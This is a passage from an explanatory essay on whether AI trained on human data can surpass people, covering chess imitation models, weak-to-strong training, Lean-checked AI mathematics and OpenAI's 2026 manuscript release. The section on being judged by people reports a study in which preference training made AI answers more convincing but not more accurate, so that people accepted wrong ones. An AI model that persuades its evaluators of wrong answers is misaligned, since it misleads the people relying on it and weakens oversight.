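A model that only imitates people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. Each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating, and nobody told it the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93% of the available points, so the model trained on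 the weaker group would easily beat the best players in that group.

The improvement comes from a kind of vote. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally between six different mistakes, with 10% making each. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time. But developers can adjust a setting called the temperature, τ, which replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 0.5, the best move gets

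0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22,

or about 73%. At very low temperatures, the model plays it almost every time. Zhang and colleagues saw the benefit only at low temperatures, and found that it came mostly from a small number of critical positions.

The method works when people make different mistakes, but a vote makes a shared mistake worse. In McCloskey's spiral tube problem, a vote would narrowly have favored the curved paths over the correct, straight one. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues think this was because those players' moves varied less. They also say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. In 2025 some of the same researchers described two other ways for a model to surpass its sources, by choosing the right expert for each question and by combining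 what different experts know.

Recent AI mathematics often combines existing ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, but also reported that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In August OpenAI released ten more results, and Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. These systems depend heavily on human work, but human mathematicians also combine other people's ideas, and *Limits to Learning* describes Einstein's theories in the same way. Learning from people therefore doesn't limit a system to what people have already worked out.

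### Being judged by people

Developers train many AI systems partly by asking people which of two answers is better. If the people can't tell good answers from bad ones, the system may learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training didn't make answers more accurate, but it did make people with limited time more likely to accept wrong ones, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

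This route could therefore pass on a human limit, but a student can learn the right method from a teacher who makes mistakes. In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a much weaker model, and with some adjustments it performed far better than the weaker model. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Most people can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes longer.

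Proofs in advanced mathematics are hard to check. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, said in 2025 that developers couldn't hire enough people to grade long proofs during training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says research-level proofs are hard to verify without experts.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published far more proofs than experts could quickly read. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports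 that the claims include progress towards the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science.

A computer has checked some of these results using Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which every step follows from stated rules. People can be confident that a Lean proof works without following it, as long as they trust a fairly small checking program and make sure that the statement being proved means what they think it means. That statement may be a few lines long even if the proof is enormous, so people have much less to judge.

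But in October, only about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts on 7 October, leaving 719, because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two depended on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

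According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. That list would also be useful for studying AI's limits.

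### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written paper that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or greater. They wrote a false proof of this, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

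Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. At one step, the paper controls the size of a function using four extra derivatives, or rates of change. The closest result in the Lean version needs five, so it is weaker, and it is proved in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean version doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't say the paper is wrong.

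They also argue that no computer program could translate written mathematics faithfully in every possible case. This doesn't rule out people or programs translating particular proofs correctly. The mismatch casts little doubt on the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

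Where a computer can check the answer, an AI system can be right about things that no human could have graded. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the original question and whether the question was worth asking. Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no checker like Lean, as with the AI research whose results the original authors rejected. Human judgement is much more likely to hold AI back in those areas.

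### Needing people to understand the result

A system might also find correct answers that people can't follow. Some of the manuscripts already seem to be like this. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one expert couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae quotes another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, who called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted called the release the beginning of human understanding, not its completion, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

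These complaints are weak evidence of cognitive closure. Bauerschmidt was objecting to bad writing, which better explanations could fix. The manuscripts also use concepts that mathematicians invented, and someone with enough patience could check any single step of a Lean proof. At worst, people might be able to verify a proof without ever understanding why it works. Vlerick and Boudry describe this gap between having a true theory and grasping it. Mathematicians have faced a similar situation since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map.

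People can also learn ideas that machines found first. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero that didn't appear in human games and showed them to four leading chess grandmasters through example positions. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions. We would expect this if Deutsch is right, but four of the world's best players learning a few ideas can't show that people can understand every machine discovery. Better evidence of closure would be a proof that mathematicians could check but still not explain after decades of work, even with help from AI systems that were good at teaching.

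The more immediate limit is time. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of the 372 groups of results, one person would need more than 14 years to understand them all. If the work people have to do takes up a fraction f of a project's original time, AI can make the project at most 1/f times faster. Suppose a discovery takes 100 days and people need another 20 to understand it. Even if AI made the discovery instantly, the project would be only six times faster.

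How much this matters depends on what people want from a result. If the aim of mathematics is human understanding, as the Association for Human Mathematics argued when it rejected OpenAI's release, then an unreadable proof achieves very little. But people often use things they don't understand. Doctors recommended aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that, if correct, solves certain logical puzzles faster than most computer scientists had thought possible. Someone could run it without knowing why it works. However, SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that it may be far too slow to be useful.

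People can also decide not to use an AI's result until they understand it. On the same day, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Others can't use the proof until the committee understands it well enough to release it, but human understanding had no effect on whether the model could find one.
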